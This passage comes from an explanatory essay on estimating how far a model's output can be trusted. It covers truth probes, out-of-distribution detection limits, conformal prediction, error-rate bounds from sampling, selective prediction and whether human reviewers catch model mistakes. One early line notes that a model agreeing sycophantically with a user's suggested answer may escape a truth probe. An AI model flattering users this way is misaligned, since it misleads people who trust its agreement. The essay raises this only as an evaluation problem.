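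A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. The failures therefore show only that a probe trained on a narrow set of examples may miss a general representation of truth, not that the model lacks one. But a truth probe is itself a learned classifier, with its own training data and possibly its own shortcuts, so someone who uses it to check an unfamiliar answer also has to consider whether the answer is unfamiliar to the probe. A gap on sycophancy is particularly awkward, because a user who has just suggested an answer is likely to believe it when the model agrees.

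### Unfamiliar context and improbable answers

An ordinary question can also appear in an unfamiliar context. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether true statements, such as that Surat is in India, were correct. They then asked again after presenting 100 statements with no real-world truth value. Some of these were about familiar fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

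A retraction here means that a model had called a true statement true and then stopped doing so. The typical model retracted 27% of statements about cities after the fictional statements and 51% to 53% after the invented ones. For definitions of words, the figures were 34% after the fictional statements and 49% to 67% after the invented ones.

These rates are very high, but they don't show that half of a model's correct answers could easily have been false, because people rarely put 100 sentences about nonexistent cities before a question. The models could also answer "neither true nor false", which counted as a retraction, and 100 sentences that really were neither may have encouraged that answer. Dies and colleagues say familiarity is associated with stability, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate familiarity from other factors.

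They also retrained probes with the fictional or invented statements labeled as true, and found retraction rates below 8%. But the probes read representations of each statement on its own, without the 100 sentences before it, so the low rates don't show whether the models' internal beliefs stayed stable while their answers changed during the conversations.

Sometimes the question is of a familiar type but the correct answer is improbable. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "gull" becomes "thyy". The decoding procedure is the same whether the message is a common sentence or a random string of words, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

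The explanation is that language models train on predicting the next word, and a good predictor takes into account how common each possible answer is:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

If the model decodes perfectly, the first factor rules out every wrong answer and the second makes no difference. If it decodes imperfectly, the second factor can decide the result. Suppose its reading of the letters favors the correct answer over a wrong one by 100 to 1, but the wrong answer is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text. Overall, the model then favors the wrong answer by 10 to 1.

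*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) described this effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

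o1-preview was less sensitive to how common the task was. Making an acronym from the second letter of each word is much rarer than using the first letters, but the model got 99.9% of the rare kind right and 100% of the common kind. A difference appeared on harder problems, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

A user may not be able to tell from the perplexity of the question that the answer is improbable, since most coded messages look like gibberish. The perplexity of the answer could even mislead them, because the model typically errs by replacing an odd but correct answer with a more ordinary one. The length of the reasoning might be a better signal, though o1-preview also wrote far more for the rare acronyms, which it nearly always got right. Current reasoning models may do better on all of these tasks, and a model that can run a decoding program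 needn't rely on probabilities to decode a message. An evaluator can test a newer model by giving it the same cipher with probable and improbable answers.

### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

In theoretical work on out-of-distribution detection, inputs come from a mixture of the training source and an unknown one:

D = (1 − α)D_in + αD_out

where α is the share of inputs from the unknown source. The detector has examples from D_in only, and has to decide which source each new input came from. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that this is impossible under several sets of conditions, though they note that some of these may not hold in practice.

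The simplest obstacle to judging a single input is that the same kinds of input can occur both in training and in the new setting. Suppose landbirds over water make up 4% of the training photographs and 40% of those from a new pond, and an input is equally likely to come from either source. The best guess is that a photograph of a landbird over water came from the pond, but that guess is wrong one time in 11, and no detector that sees only the kind of bird and background can do better. A test on a single input can't reliably detect a change in how common each kind of photograph is, but comparing a few hundred photographs from the pond with the training data would reveal it easily.

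It isn't enough for the sources to have no inputs in common, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove. A detector has only finitely many training examples, and without further assumptions it can't know which source the space between them belongs to. Their results depend on what else we can assume:

| Assumption about the two sources | Can a detector learn to separate them? |
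|---|---|
| They don't overlap | Not in general |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the frequencies of one source vary smoothly | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the training source fills a region without dents or holes | Not in general, if inputs have two or more dimensions |

Even when the answer is yes, the number of examples needed may depend on the training source, so the evaluator can't always know in advance how many are enough. Under the second and third assumptions, a fixed number is enough if the training source fills a region of limited size.

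If there is a gap of at least τ between inputs from the training source and inputs from the unknown source, the detector can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an input from the unknown source, although it may reject many from the training source until it has enough examples. This method is much like Virani and colleagues' fixed-distance rule without the label check, so the theorem helps explain when their rule should work. But a photograph of a warbler can be very similar to one of a gull, and the evaluator has no way to know how wide the gap is.

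Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detectors do reasonably well on many standard tests, perhaps because the data in those tests have convenient properties. A negative result means that no detector works for every pair of sources that meets the assumption, but a particular detector may still work in a particular hospital.

### Unfamiliar inputs and false outputs

Even a perfect detector would only identify where an input came from, not whether the model's answer is true. Virani and colleagues' results for ordinary digits show the difference. For every 1,000 digits, the fixed-distance rule and the network's labels work out roughly as follows:

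| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| The nearby training digits support the label | 588 | 2 |
| They don't, or there are none nearby | 372 | 38 |

The second row also includes digits whose neighbors have mixed labels, so it covers ambiguous digits as well as unfamiliar ones. Lack of support is good evidence of danger here, since that row contains 38 of the 40 errors and has an error rate of 9.3%, compared with 0.3% in the first row. By the 5% threshold we used for the Covid detector, a label without support could easily have been false. Yet 372 of the labels in that row, more than nine in ten, are correct, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as errors.

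The top right cell is small because the digits came from the same collection as the training data. If a network represents only the background, every photograph with water behind the bird would resemble its training data. At a pond where half the birds are landbirds, half of its "waterbird" labels would then be wrong. A model can also be right about very unusual inputs if its rule still works for them, as with o1-preview's acronyms.

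Unfamiliarity therefore can't be part of the definition of an unsafe output. It affects both how likely an error is and how well we know that likelihood, because we can infer little from past accuracy about inputs unlike any in the record. Its strength as a warning also depends on the setting. In the tests on handwritten digits, labels without support were wrong 9% of the time on ordinary digits and 98% of the time on digits altered to fool the network. Before relying on any of these signals, an evaluator should collect cases from where people will use the model and measure the error rate separately for flagged and unflagged cases.

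## Estimating the error rate for cases like this one

Measuring flagged and unflagged cases separately is a step toward estimating the local error rate, the share of false outputs among cases like the one at hand. Most guarantees that come with a model concern an average over all cases, so even a valid one can be of very little help to the person at the pond in judging how often the model is wrong about warblers in the reeds.

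### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, is a good example because its guarantee is a theorem. It returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the true one with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version for a classifier:

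1. Collect n labeled examples that the model didn't see in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each example a score, which is one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true label. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For an error rate of α, let q be the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, return every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

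With 500 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 451st score. Suppose q is 0.8, so a label needs a probability of at least 20% to be in the set. If the network gives a new photograph 75% for "gull", 22% for "warbler" and 3% for "duck", the set is {gull, warbler}.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 501 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands among the lowest 451 is therefore 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds even if the network is bad, although a bad network produces large sets.

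Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the true label, and the 90% is an average over both calibration sets and inputs. An unlucky calibration set gives lower coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates say coverage is typically between 88% and 92% with 1,000 calibration examples. The average over inputs matters more for a single output. In their example, group A makes up 90% of the population and group B the other 10%. If the sets always contain the true label for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90%.

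The 90% applies to all sets together, so the person at the pond can't assume that a set containing only "gull" has a 90% chance of being right. Suppose there are only two labels, "gull" and "warbler", and 400 out of 1,000 photographs get both. Those 400 sets can't be wrong, so if no set is empty, all 100 errors fall among the 600 sets with one label, and one in six of those is wrong.

### Why no method can promise this for every input

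The person at the pond would prefer conditional coverage, which requires that for every photograph x

P(the set contains the true label | the photograph is x) ≥ 1 − α

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a proof that works roughly as follows.

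Suppose that a method has this guarantee for every possible source of photographs, and that for one photograph x it usually returns only {gull}. Now imagine a second source that is identical except that, once in a trillion draws, it produces exactly x with the true label "warbler". A calibration set of 500 will almost never include this extra case, so the method will include "warbler" in its set for x about equally often with either source. But the first source practically never produces exactly x, so when x comes from the second source, it is almost certainly a warbler. The guarantee therefore requires the method to include "warbler" at least 90% of the time for the second source, which means including it about as often for the first. The same argument works for every other label.

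For predictions of a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the method has to return intervals that are infinitely long on average. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove a version of this result that also covers classifiers. With 1,000 possible labels and a 90% guarantee, the set has to contain at least 900 labels on average. A method that ignored the photograph and returned every label 90% of the time, and none otherwise, would do just as well. This holds even for well-behaved data, because the guarantee must also cover data sources the method will never be used on.

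The theorem assumes that every exact input has zero probability. If an input consists of a few yes-or-no answers, the same combinations recur, so an evaluator can calibrate each one separately. The number of possible digital photographs is also finite, but it is so large that the problem remains in practice.

The theorem rules out only the guarantee, so a method may still come close to 90% for every kind of photograph at a particular pond. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers software for measuring how close.

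One compromise is to require coverage only for groups above a certain size. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered a doctor who wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of her patients. A crude way to get this is to require 99.5% coverage overall, which makes the intervals very wide. Only 0.5% of all her predictions are then wrong, so even if every error falls in one such group, that group's error rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes whatever odd collection of patients the errors happen to fall on.

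### Guarantees for chosen groups and known changes

The evaluator can avoid this result by naming the groups in advance, for instance photographs with reeds and photographs without, and calculating a separate q from each group's calibration examples. Every group then has at least 90% coverage. If a group has fewer than nine calibration examples, position (n + 1)(1 − α) lies beyond the end of the list and the method has to return every label. For 99% coverage, each group needs at least 99 examples to avoid this.

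The groups may also overlap, as long as there aren't too many ways to draw them. Barber and colleagues considered all groups of the form "everything within some distance of a given case". These groups seem to be what a user wants, but they require more labeled examples as the number of values describing each case grows. Under a slightly stronger version of the requirement, they prove that no method can beat the crude solution with n labeled examples if each case has at least 2n + 1 values. The ImageNet pictures discussed earlier have 150,528 values each, so an evaluator who measured distance in pixels would need more than 75,000 labeled examples before that result no longer applied.

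Another version guarantees coverage for each true label, so at least 90% of warblers get a set that includes "warbler". This helps someone counting warblers, but the person at the pond needs to know what share of "gull" labels are wrong.

Recent methods are designed to choose useful groups automatically or to replace groups with assumptions. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a second model to sort inputs by how much confidence the classifier deserves, then aims for coverage on both sides of each cutoff, so three cutoffs give six partly overlapping groups. If the second model also wrongly rates warblers in reeds as easy cases, they will stay hidden in a high-confidence group.

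*Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) builds the set from the calibration examples nearest to the new case. It bounds local coverage if the data are regular enough around that case, an assumption that excludes the imaginary warbler in the proof above. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) bounds the typical gap between the coverage at an input and the target. One part of the bound depends on how well the chosen family of functions approximates the ideal cutoff, and more data won't reduce it. The other part shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about eight times as many examples.

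If the mix of cases changes in a known way, the evaluator can reweight the calibration set. Suppose patients over 80 make up 10% of the calibration set and 30% of the patients at a new hospital. Each of their scores then gets a weight of 3, and every other patient's score gets a weight of 0.78. This restores the average guarantee at the new hospital under covariate shift, where the frequencies of inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input doesn't. The guarantee is exact only if the weights are known (*KMM-CP*, 2026). With estimated weights, it depends on how accurate the estimates are.

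During a SARS outbreak, an x-ray that fits Covid and SARS equally well is more likely to show SARS. The outbreak is therefore not a covariate shift, because it changes the most likely label for the same image. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) can handle changes in both inputs and labels if the evaluator specifies in advance a family of changes that includes the real one. Its error bound for a group is inversely proportional to how common the group is, so rare groups again get the weakest guarantee.

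Coverage can fall far below its target when nobody has anticipated the change in the data. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied predictions from tabular data that the Covid pandemic disrupted. With a target of 90%, coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on the validation data and from 12% to 100% at test time. A method that keeps adjusting its cutoff restored average coverage after severe changes, but its prediction sets became much less informative.

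### Testing on cases from the setting

The most direct way to estimate the local error rate is to check a random sample of similar cases from the same setting. For the person at the pond, these are photographs taken there that the classifier labeled "gull". An expert looks at each one and counts the birds that aren't gulls.

Suppose that the expert finds no errors among n photographs. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

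(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean cases, the bound is 0.99%. Getting below the 5% threshold we used for the Covid detector takes 59 clean cases. The doctor who wanted all 100 diagnoses to be correct needed an error rate of about 0.05% for each, and showing that would take about 6,000 clean cases.

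The 95% describes the procedure. If many such bounds are calculated from random samples, at most 5% of them will be too low. The 95% isn't the chance that this classifier is wrong less than 1% of the time, because that chance would also depend on what we believed before the test. If the expert finds an error, it has to stay in the count. One error in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes independent random draws from the cases the evaluator wants to know about. Three hundred photographs of ten birds are not independent. If the classifier gets all the photographs of a given bird right or all of them wrong, the sample counts as only ten cases and the bound is 26%. Photographs that visitors chose to upload may be clearer than the ones they deleted. A winter sample, taken when there are no warblers, gives no bound for the spring. If the expert overlooks half of the classifier's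 errors, 300 apparently clean cases give a bound of about 2%.

Developers can break the assumption by testing too often. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a standard guarantee for a test set holds only if the set played no part in choosing the model, which means using it once. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a classifier on separate samples of 300, and each version has a true error rate of 1%. The chance that at least one version makes no errors on its sample is about 63%. If the developer reports only that version, readers will wrongly conclude that the test shows an error rate below 1%.

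Changing the model's settings can also invalidate the test, even if the questions stay the same. Companies often quantize language models, which means storing their numbers less precisely to save memory. They can also change the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) compared 12 such configurations across eight models and four sets of questions. It found that calibrating and testing with the same configuration can substantially overstate the coverage users get with a different one, by amounts that varied between models and datasets. Evaluators should therefore test the configuration that people will use.

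### Averages that hide a group

A random sample contains few cases from rare groups. In the Waterbirds dataset, 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds with land behind them, so a random sample of 300 would include three or four. If the classifier got four out of four right, its error rate on that group could still be as high as 53%. The model that scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background could look excellent in a test of this size.

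*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) found a similar gap in three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs of their faces. IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of the faces overall, but 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The Waterbirds and *Gender Shades* measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are old.

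The gap hasn't disappeared. In December 2025, news reports described tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory of the face-search program that police use with the Police National Database. At one of the program's lower settings, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. These rates cover only searches for people who aren't in the database. To estimate what share of the program's matches are false, an officer would also need to know how often police search for such people.

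### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Checking labels takes time, and a hospital may have thousands of new x-rays before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a way to use such data in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022):

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labeled examples from the original source. Suppose it is 95%.
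2. Find the confidence level that 95% of those examples exceed.
3. Count the share of unlabeled examples from the new setting that exceed the same level. That share is the estimated accuracy.

If only 80% of the new x-rays exceed the confidence threshold, the model's estimated accuracy on them is 80%. In tests on image and text collections, this method was considerably more accurate than earlier ones. It relies on the model's confidence falling as its accuracy falls.

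A shortcut can break that link. A network trained on Waterbirds that responds only to the background classifies about 95% of the training photographs correctly. If it is less confident about water than about land, the least confident 5% of those photographs would all have water behind the bird, and they would make up about 19% of the photographs with water. At a pond where every photograph has water, the method would therefore estimate an accuracy of about 81%. If half the birds there are landbirds, the true accuracy is 50%. The estimate would still be 81% if every bird were a landbird, because the network responds only to the background, which would be the same.

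No better calculation can solve this in general. Suppose two hospitals have identical collections of x-rays, including 100 that fit Covid and SARS equally well, but those 100 patients have Covid in one hospital and SARS in the other. The model's outputs are the same in both, so any estimate based only on the images and outputs must be the same too, even though the model's accuracy differs. Garg and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the change, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier for the new setting. Grote and colleagues cite this work when they note that methods for predicting shifts are proven to work only under stylized conditions.

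Estimates from unlabeled data are therefore more useful as a warning than as a substitute for checking. A sharp fall in confidence is a reason to investigate, but the model can still be making errors when its confidence is steady. The hospital would learn more about the errors it fears by checking even 59 randomly chosen outputs.

### Failures too rare to sample

Showing by random testing that an error happens less than once in a million outputs would take about three million cases without an error. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied alternatives to random testing in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Using small transformers and inputs drawn from precisely defined distributions, they estimated how often a model would choose a particular token as its most likely output. The tokens they tested were chosen between once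 in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

One approach is importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the event and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x and r(x) its probability in the altered sample, each event counts p(x)/r(x) times:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ (p(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ)) × [1 if the event happens at xᵢ, otherwise 0]

Suppose a model fails on half the inputs of a kind that normally appears once in a million. An evaluator draws 1,000 inputs, makes half of them this kind, and sees 250 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in two million. This matches the true rate, which random testing would have needed millions of inputs to find.

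The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and fits a probability distribution to its internal numbers. Suppose the right label scores 5 points more than the wrong one on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the differences follow a bell curve, the wrong label will score higher about three times in ten million, even if nobody has ever seen it happen. But a thousand ordinary inputs give little evidence about the shape of the curve so far from its center.

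Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling worked better than extrapolation, and that both worked better than random sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding the inputs that cause the failure. If it misses a whole kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show that it is. The method also requires p(x), the probability of each input, and nobody can write that down for every photograph someone might take at a pond. So a hospital or a birdwatcher can't yet get a usable figure from these results.

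In the longer term, the Alignment Research Center aims to build a heuristic estimator, a program that would estimate a quantity from formal arguments about how a network computes its outputs, even if those arguments fell short of a proof. For instance, to estimate the sum of 20 unknown digits, such a program would start with 20 × 4.5 = 90. If an argument showed that one digit was a 5, the program would raise its estimate to 90.5. The center hopes to estimate a network's error rate in the same way, including errors that no test has triggered.

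Among other properties, the researchers want the estimator to be unable to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any it could predict. Their attempts to define this precisely ran into trouble even on fairly simple mathematical problems. Whether an efficient estimator of this kind exists is an open question, so the work is still research and can't yet be used as a tool.

### How narrow should the group be?

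"Cases like this one" can describe many groups. Statisticians and philosophers call the choice between them the reference-class problem, and it is the generality problem again, in terms of frequencies. Suppose that an expert has checked 3,000 "gull" labels from ponds across the region. Of these, 300 come from this pond, and 30 of those show birds in its reeds. The expert found no errors at all:

| Group of "gull" labels | Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
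|---|---|---|
| Ponds across the region | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| This pond | 300 | 1.0% |
| The reeds at this pond | 30 | 9.5% |

The bird in front of the camera is in the reeds, so the last row fits it best. The classifier made no mistakes on the 30 cases in that row, but 30 is too few to show that its error rate there is below 5%.

On its own, the first row gives almost the same bound for birds in these reeds as the 30 cases do. An error rate of 0.1% over the whole region would allow three errors in 3,000 labels. Birds in these reeds make up 1% of the labels, so if all three errors happened there, the error rate in the reeds would be 10%. This calculation is the doctor's crude solution in reverse. The other 2,970 photographs help only if we assume that the classifier does about as well in the reeds as elsewhere, which is in doubt for a classifier that may rely on the background.

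The assumption can be reasonable for other features. If the evaluator knows of no way the day of the week could affect the birds or the photographs, Tuesdays don't need a separate group. Searches for shortcuts help the evaluator decide which divisions are worth the loss of data, because they show which features change the error rate.

The evaluator also has to allow for the number of groups. With 20 groups, each with its own 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be well over half. To be 95% sure of all 20 at once, the evaluator can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20. This raises the bound for a clean sample from about 3/n to about 6/n, so each group needs about twice as many cases to get the same bound.

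An evaluator can sometimes overcome the shortage by choosing where to collect new cases. If the next 29 labels from the reeds were also correct, the upper bound on the error rate there would fall below 5%. If the 29 labels came from around the region instead, they would include perhaps one bird in those reeds.

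## Deciding whether to believe, check or set aside the output

Suppose the expert has checked enough photographs to estimate that 3% of the classifier's "gull" labels in the reeds are wrong. Whether that rate is low enough to accept a label unchecked depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much work it would take to check.

Let p be the local error rate, L the loss from a false belief and c the cost of a check that settles the matter. Accepting an output costs pL on average, and checking it costs c. Accepting without a check is therefore cheaper when

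pL < c, or p < c/L

If believing a false output is 20 times as bad as having to check it, the threshold for checking is a 1/20 chance of error. This is one way to get the 5% we have been using for the Covid detector.

People can also set an output aside. If s is the loss from going without an answer, the best option is the one with the smallest expected loss: pL for believing the output, c for checking it, or s for setting it aside. A birdwatcher loses almost nothing by leaving a line in a notebook blank, but a doctor has to put the patient somewhere. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a program should reject an input, given the losses from errors and rejections.

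At hospital A, 1.9% of "Covid" results are false. Accepting one carries an average loss of 0.37c, so the doctor should accept it. At hospital B, 48.9% are false and the average loss is 9.8c, so she should order the check. If the loss from a false result is 200 times the loss from a check, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and hospital A should check its "Covid" results too.

### When the error rate is uncertain

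The doctor may not know which kind of hospital she is in. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a SARS outbreak has made her hospital like hospital B. She can then expect about 10% of the "Covid" results she sees to be false, allowing for positive results being more common during an outbreak. She should check, even though there is probably no outbreak. With these costs, a 4% chance of an outbreak is enough to justify checking.

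She also learns from her checks which situation she is in. Twenty checks would usually find at most one false result in hospital A and about ten in hospital B. The first few checks can therefore be worth making even when the effort of each one slightly outweighs the harm of the error it might prevent.

The 30 clean photographs from the reeds are a harder case. Someone who initially considered every error rate equally likely would now expect a rate of about 3%, below the 5% threshold, but the 95% upper bound is 9.5%, above it. For a single decision, the expected rate is the right figure, although it depends on what the person believed before the test. A hospital that will apply the same rule to thousands of patients has a reason to use the upper bound, because if its estimate is too low, it will repeat the mistake many times.

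### Models that answer only when they are confident

A model can save people some of this work by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, the model gives each answer a confidence score and returns only the answers that score above a threshold. Coverage here means the share of inputs the model answers, unlike coverage in conformal prediction. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it returns.

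Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs and we rank the labels from most to least confident. The seventh and the tenth are wrong:

| Labels returned | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| The six most confident | 60% | 0% |
| The eight most confident | 80% | 12.5% |
| All ten | 100% | 20% |

A risk–coverage curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold. With a perfect ranking, the two errors would come last, and the classifier could return eight labels without a mistake.

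Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study why real models fall short of this ideal. A common remedy is to rescale the confidence scores to match the model's actual accuracy, but this helps little. If labels with 99% confidence are right only 80% of the time, developers can change the 99% to 80%, but those labels usually still rank highest by confidence. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking more in their tests.

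A set of answers can also have a low selective risk and still include the ones most worth checking. Suppose a model returns 100 answers, of which 90 have a 1% chance of being wrong and the 10 least confident have a 31% chance. The average is 4%, so accepting all 100 would meet a 5% limit, but the policy with the lowest expected loss is to accept the 90 and check the 10.

The ranking tends to get worse when conditions change. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on increasingly degraded photographs, and on cancer images from a different hospital system than the training data. The larger the change, the further the models fell below the ideal curve, because they gave high confidence to more of their errors. A threshold that gave a 5% risk at the old hospital may therefore give a much higher risk at the new one. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) offers guarantees for changes of a limited size, if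 the same inputs still lead to the same errors. It never certifies a policy that answers nothing, since that policy would avoid every error but be useless.

Language models can learn to decline questions during training, or a separate program can withhold their less confident answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared these approaches on three small open models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL, the strongest of the training methods they tested, rewards a correct answer with 1 point, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Their own method trains the model only to answer correctly, then uses a probe to decide which answers to withhold. To make the comparison fair, they set the probe's threshold so that both models answered the same share of questions. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

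| Questions | Share answered | Wrong answers, TruthRL | Wrong answers, accuracy training and probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50% | 37% | 33% |
| PopQA | 20% | 31% | 25% |
| TriviaQA | 78% | 15% | 14% |

The two methods were about equally good on the other two models. TruthRL had lower error rates than a confidence threshold applied to the original, untrained model, but mainly because the training had improved the model's answers. A good confidence measure was about as accurate in choosing which answers to withhold.

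None of the error rates in the table is close to 5%. On TriviaQA, the probe could reduce the error rate to 3%, but only by withholding more than half of the answers. Larger current models probably do better, but someone who sees a model decline some questions still can't assume that the answers it gives are reliable.

*MuninAI* (2026) describes software that runs language models for research groups. In one reported test, the software reduced the error rate on attempted answers from 51.8% to 10.4%, while the share of questions attempted fell from 84.4% to 62.8%. Refusals alone can't explain the improvement, because the share of all questions answered correctly rose from about 41% to 56%.

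Asking a model to verify its own answers can also help, but how much depends on the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-verification gave one model an error rate of 27.1% at 80% coverage on ARC-Challenge, compared with 36.9% for a simple confidence measure. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another simple measure did better than self-verification. For content moderation, *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that all six models tested made fewer errors on their most confident half of the items than on a random half. But the error rate on the confident half ranged from 4.4% to 33.2%, so users have to measure the risk for their own model and questions.

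### Does the user have to know that the output is safe?

Externalists in epistemology hold that a belief can be knowledge because of facts that the believer isn't aware of, such as the reliability of their method. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, illustrate this with an expert birdwatcher and a novice who both correctly believe that a bird is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert recognizes the bird, while the novice guesses. The expert's belief is justified even if they can't explain how they recognized the bird and haven't first proved that their eye is reliable. Smart and colleagues say that someone who relies on a good bird classifier is justified in the same way.

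If knowledge required knowing that one's belief is safe, knowledge would be hard to get. The person at the pond would need evidence that the label is safe, then evidence that this evidence is safe, and so on.

Externalism doesn't much help someone choosing what to rely on. Suppose two apps label a bird "gull", one because of its bill and the other because of the water. An externalist can say that only the first app's user knows it is a gull. Someone deciding which app to install can't act on that difference without evidence of it, such as the results of a test on warblers over water. They can stop testing when another test would be more trouble than the errors it is likely to prevent.

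Smart and colleagues also mention dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarizes light. Crude oil polarizes light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in it and get stuck. The rule works well over a clean pond, and the insect never needs evidence that it does. But a person who knows there has been an oil spill nearby has a reason to doubt the rule.

Epistemologists use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a belief. Some defeaters are evidence that the belief itself is false, as when an app identifies a bird as one species and an ornithologist says it is a warbler. Others only cast doubt on the method, as when you read on a notice at the pond that the app confuses birds in the reeds.

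A defeater can remove a person's justification even if their belief is true. Suppose the doctor at hospital A reads in the newspaper that SARS has reached her town. The report is mistaken, her patient has Covid and the detector is as reliable as ever. But she now has good reason to think that a "Covid" result could easily be false, so she should check before she believes it. If the newspaper prints a correction, she can go back to accepting the results. Goldman's original theory allowed for this by counting a belief as justified only if no other reliable process available to the person would have led them to give it up.

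The signals of unfamiliarity discussed earlier can also be defeaters. A user who ignores a warning that the photograph is unlike the training data isn't justified in accepting the label just because it turns out to be correct. The absence of a warning means much less, unless a problem would have triggered one.

### Can people catch the model's mistakes?

Developers often propose that a person review each output. This only helps if people notice when the model is wrong, and experiments suggest that they don't do so reliably.

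Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments in the four experiments of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Most had help from a simple model that added up a price from features such as floor area. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the first experiment, 1,250 people judged ten ordinary apartments and then two of these unusual ones. Some saw how the model calculated its price, others saw only the price, and a control group had no model.

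On ordinary apartments, people with the model estimated prices more accurately than the control group, but less accurately than if they had copied the model's price. On the unusual apartment with a real sale price, they did worse than the control group. They corrected the model's estimate, but not enough, and they corrected it even less when shown how the model worked. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had much the same results.

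Two changes seemed to help. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw its workings then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the harm from seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared for participants who saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the workings had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

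In *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), participants estimated house prices with the help of a model that did better than people on houses like those in its training data and worse on other kinds. Participants who didn't know how such models work relied on it more for the unfamiliar houses, where they should have relied on it less. This makes some sense, since an unfamiliar house is also harder for a person to price.

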